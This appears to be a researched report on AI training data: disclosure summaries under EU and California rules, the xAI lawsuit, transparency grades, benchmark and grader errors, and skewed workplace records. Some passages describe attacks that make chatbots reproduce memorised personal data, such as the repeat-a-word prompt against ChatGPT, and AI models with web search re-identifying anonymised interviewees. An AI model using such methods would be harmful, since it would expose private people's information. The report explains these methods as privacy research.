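In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirms that it obtained private datasets of text, images, video and audio from third parties, and describes them as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also says that experienced professionals created data representing real-world knowledge work. A reader cannot tell from this whether the private datasets include any company's emails. Where the form asks for crawled domains, OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories and legal resources.

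The form is also too coarse to show how close developers are to using up public text. It offers three size ranges for text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and Epoch's estimated effective stock of 400 trillion would both fall in that range.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin finds and grades these summaries. It had found 39 by early August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. The table shows some of the grades, which run from A+ to F. The usefulness grade measures whether people could act on the information,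 for example to enforce a copyright.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades measure disclosure, so a model with a D+ may have excellent training data. The high grades for Pleias and Apertus show that developers can complete the form well, but both are much smaller projects than the leading laboratories and have less to lose by naming their sources.

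### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data on 12 topics. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), these include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected the data. The law asks only for a high-level summary and sets no penalties of its own, although the state could sue under its unfair competition law.

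OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It mentions data accessed through third-party partnerships but doesn't identify the partners. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic similarly general. Anthropic's *Model training notice* does say that the company buys some datasets and may use non-public ones.

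xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also says the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, and that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

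The trade-secret argument is stronger for bought data than for web text. Rivals already know that developers use Common Crawl, but a developer that has found an unusually useful archive could lose its advantage by naming the seller. Developers could avoid that risk by publishing how many companies supplied records, from which industries and countries, and whether the employees agreed, though neither law requires this.

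### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the test changed. Fifty-five of the questions were new, some of the others were stricter, and only nine stayed the same. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, so the researchers collected information about the other six themselves.

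Some of the decline is probably real. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all scored lower than the year before, with drops from two points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed earlier.

Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies met 31 per cent of the criteria on how they acquire data and 15 per cent of those on what it contains, such as its size and mix of languages. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. IBM scored 95 overall, so a company can meet nearly all of the index's disclosure criteria, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to build the most capable model.

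None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters for work data because a developer that buys tasks from the suppliers who write workplace tests could raise its score without making the model better at other work.

### Why outsiders can check web text but not bought records

Anyone can download Common Crawl, so researchers can study its contents and dispute one another's results, as Visokay and colleagues did with Pew's.

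Purchased archives exist only in a few confidential copies. The Spirit archive has a public inventory and an independent reviewer, but outside researchers cannot search it. Most other archives have no public inventory.

A former employee could give a model the opening of an old email and see whether it continues with the original text. A match on a long, unusual message would be strong evidence that the model had seen it, but no match would prove little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

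Lawsuits can force more disclosure. In a copyright case about magazines, Meta identified only nine issues over a 17-year period as training material, and the judge called that number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The magazines' owners could challenge the answer because they knew what they had published, but an office worker may not know that a broker has sold their messages.

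### Models that repeat private text

In the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot, in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes produced text from its training data instead. With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and about 17 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

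In the same year, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested workplace email more directly. They further trained GPT-2 models on case law, health-care text and emails, then tried to extract names and other personal details. Their attacks recovered up to ten times as many details as earlier attacks. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence a model, reduced the leaks, but the attacks could still extract about 3 per cent of the personal details.

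Repetition makes leaks much more likely. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage about 1,000 times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Company email is already repetitive, and a developer that followed the Apple mixture experiments would also repeat a small archive many times.

Using the records only in post-training does not remove the risk of leaks. Federico Barbero and colleagues showed in 2025 that open models readily reproduce data used in imitation training and reinforcement learning. They found that counting only near-exact copies would have understated the amount at least tenfold, because a model may change the wording and keep the substance. The FlexOlmo test counted only near-exact copies, so it may have missed some leaks.

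### Identifying people after names are removed

Two experiments support the argument members of Congress made in the Spirit case, that removing names does not make records anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with identifying details removed. Tianshi Li gave ordinary AI models with web search 24 of these interviews, in which scientists described specific work. The models linked six of them to published research, which in some cases identified the person interviewed.

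Simon Lermen and colleagues tested the method at a larger scale in 2026. Their system extracted clues from text written under pseudonyms, searched a second collection for likely matches and compared the best candidates. In its best result, it correctly matched 68 per cent of people, and nine in ten of the matches it made were correct. The best older method found almost none. The researchers used public posts, but a work archive has more text per person and more facts that colleagues could recognise.

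Records that use the same code for a person throughout are especially easy to trace. Suppose an airline has 4,000 flight attendants and puts four on each flight. An attendant posts holiday photos that show she worked one flight in March and another in April. The March roster narrows her code to four. If the airline assigned crews at random, the chance that any of the other three also worked the April flight would be about

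3 × 3/3,999 ≈ 0.2 per cent,

so two photos would nearly always identify her. Real crews often fly together, which makes a third photo useful. Anyone who had the archive could then read everything else filed under her code.

### What removal takes out

A developer can prevent this by using a new code for each document or by deleting dates, places and job titles, but either step makes the records less useful. For example, buyers pay for the links between records, and new codes break them.

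In the login repair described earlier, the engineers solved the problem by noticing capital letters in email addresses. Software that replaces each address with the word "EMAIL" would delete the only clue. A tool could substitute invented addresses that keep the capitals, but only if its designers guessed that capitals might matter.

Experiments have also found a conflict between protecting privacy and keeping data useful. Rui Xin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a collection of medical questions. Rewriting the text with differential privacy protected more of it but made the result much less useful for later tasks. A buyer of workplace data therefore has to choose between weaker privacy and less useful data, and will usually know more about the loss of usefulness than the employees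 know about the risk to them.

### AI-written text in work records

Buyers often want company records because people wrote them, but much recent business writing has been written or edited with AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, by late 2024, language models had written or substantially edited about 18 per cent of the text in consumer complaints about financial firms, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases and just under 10 per cent in small firms' job advertisements. These are all public documents, and nobody has published a similar estimate for internal email. People may use AI more often to polish a press release than a message to a colleague.

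An AI-text detector would help little with chat messages because they are so short. A 20-token Teams message has about 80 characters, and Visokay and colleagues excluded web pages with fewer than 500. A message's date is a better guide to whether a person wrote it. If Spirit's staff sent email at a steady rate from January 2018 to May 2026, about 58 per cent of the archive, or 58 million emails, predates ChatGPT. People almost certainly wrote those emails, but the emails show how they worked before they had AI to help them.

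Data from paid contributors has the same problem, as Veselovsky's crowdworking experiment showed. In a follow-up, the same group estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used a language model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half. The AI-assisted answers were good but resembled one another, so a buyer that checks only quality would accept them and get less varied data.

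### Errors in expert-made tasks and graders

Tasks that specialists write or check can still be flawed. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real software repairs, and it runs tests on a model's code to decide whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers examine 1,699 of its tasks. They rejected 68 per cent, mostly because the instructions were too vague or the tests could fail a correct repair. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as a verified set.

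In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its models often failed, from a set of 500 coding tasks that programmers had already checked. At least 59 per cent of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the full set. A company that turns old tickets into tasks would face the same problem.

Written questions have similar faults. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18 per cent after their own review. The estimates depend on how strictly a reviewer treats disputed answers.

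Grading office work is harder still, because two good reports can look quite different. In GDPval, human experts comparing documents agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time.

Grading errors do the most harm when a task is difficult. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. If a model gets 20 of 100 attempts right, the grader rewards 19 good answers and 8 bad ones, so 30 per cent of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model gets 80 right, the grader rewards 76 good answers and 2 bad ones, so under 3 per cent are wrong. A developer that buys hard tasks to teach new skills therefore needs better graders than one that buys easy tasks.

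### When the records come from the wrong mix of work

Accurate, human-written records can still mislead if they come from an unusual group of workplaces. Suppose 80 per cent of a developer's records come from software firms, but software is only 10 per cent of the work its customers want done. The model gets 90 per cent of software tasks right and 50 per cent of the others. If the developer tests it on tasks drawn from the same records, the score is

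0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent.

For the customers, the success rate is

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 per cent.

The test tasks may all be new to the model and correctly marked. The gap of 28 points arises entirely from the mix.

Data from real users can overrepresent some kinds of work. Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude by occupation in early 2025 and found that 37.2 per cent involved computer and mathematical work, a field that employs 3.4 per cent of American workers. A developer that trained on chats with this mix would overrepresent that work about 11 times relative to its share of employment. The sample reflects who used Claude at the time, and the mix has probably changed as more people have taken up AI.

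Tests of AI agents also concentrate on programming, although most employment and pay are in other kinds of work. Zora Wang and colleagues found this in a 2026 study that matched 43 tests, with more than 72,000 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification. A developer that uses these tests to decide which data to buy could therefore keep buying software records because they raise its scores.

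The Data Provenance Initiative, which also ran the 2024 audit of web restrictions, examined nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets in 608 languages. Although the number of datasets has grown, it found that the relative representation of languages and regions had not improved significantly since 2013. Organisations in Africa and South America had produced less than 0.2 per cent of the content. No equivalent audit exists for the records developers buy, because nobody outside the trade has a list of them.

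### Who is missing from the new data

The known sellers of company records are mostly failed start-ups, which tend to be small, young software firms that use chat programs such as Slack. Hospitals, schools, local councils and family businesses seldom close in that way. Confidentiality duties make it difficult for banks, clinics and law firms to sell their records. People who clean, drive or build for a living write few emails, so even a complete archive of their employer's messages would contain little of their work.

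An airline's records add another industry to the training data but reflect only one set of rules. European law entitles many passengers to cash compensation for long delays, while American law generally does not. A model trained on an American airline's customer service records could reject valid claims in Europe, and the buyer would not notice unless it tested the model on European cases.

Meta's recordings came from American employees of one technology company, many of them engineers, so they would show little of how a town hall clerk deals with an incomplete form.

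Privacy protections further limit what the data covers. Google agreed not to receive Spirit's safety and disciplinary records, so a model that used the archive would be trained on many ordinary shifts but few of the formal procedures that follow an accident or a complaint. The exclusion is reasonable, and a developer that needs such cases would have to commission fictional examples.

### Ways to correct the mix

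The easiest correction is weighting, in which a developer weights each record by that kind of work's share among its customers divided by its share in the records. In the software example, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 for software and 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 for everything else. This gives the correct test score of 54 per cent.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends on a small number of records. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted records as

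n<sub>eff</sub> = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 test tasks, this comes to about 246. Weighting also cannot help with work that is missing entirely, because a dataset with no hospital records, for example, has none to weight.

Weighting a test corrects the score but doesn't improve the model. A developer could also change the training mix, but in this example it would have to show the model each non-software record 36 times as often as each software record, well beyond the 15 to 20 repeats that worked best in the mixture experiments.

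A better remedy is to sample more widely. For the $10 million that Google bid for one airline's records, a developer could buy between 100 and 1,000 start-up archives at typical prices. These would cover a wider variety of people and habits, but they would all still come from failed start-ups. To cover other industries, a developer would have to approach healthy companies, which have more to lose from a sale and would probably charge more.

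Paying volunteers, the alternative suggested earlier for Meta, gives developers more control because they can set quotas by occupation, country and language and keep a clear record of the terms. The 1,000 office workers in the earlier estimate, spread evenly over 50 occupations, would mean 20 people in each. Volunteers may differ from those who refuse, and a worker cannot consent on behalf of the customers and colleagues whose messages appear on the screen.

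The remaining option is to train where the data stays, as FlexOlmo allows. A hospital or bank that would never sell its records might agree to this. Since parameters can leak text, it would also want differential privacy, and the best-documented example shows what that costs. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, under a guarantee with a privacy setting ε of 2. Apart from a tiny allowance, this means that adding or removing any one passage of 1,024 tokens can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most

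e<sup>ε</sup> = e² ≈ 7.4.

Google trained its VaultGemma model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single passage can influence the model. Google tested whether the model would continue passages from its training data and detected no memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Because the limit applies to single passages, it would not fully protect a nurse whose name appears in thousands of messages. If records never leave a hospital, an outside auditor would also have to rely on the hospital's own account of what they contain.
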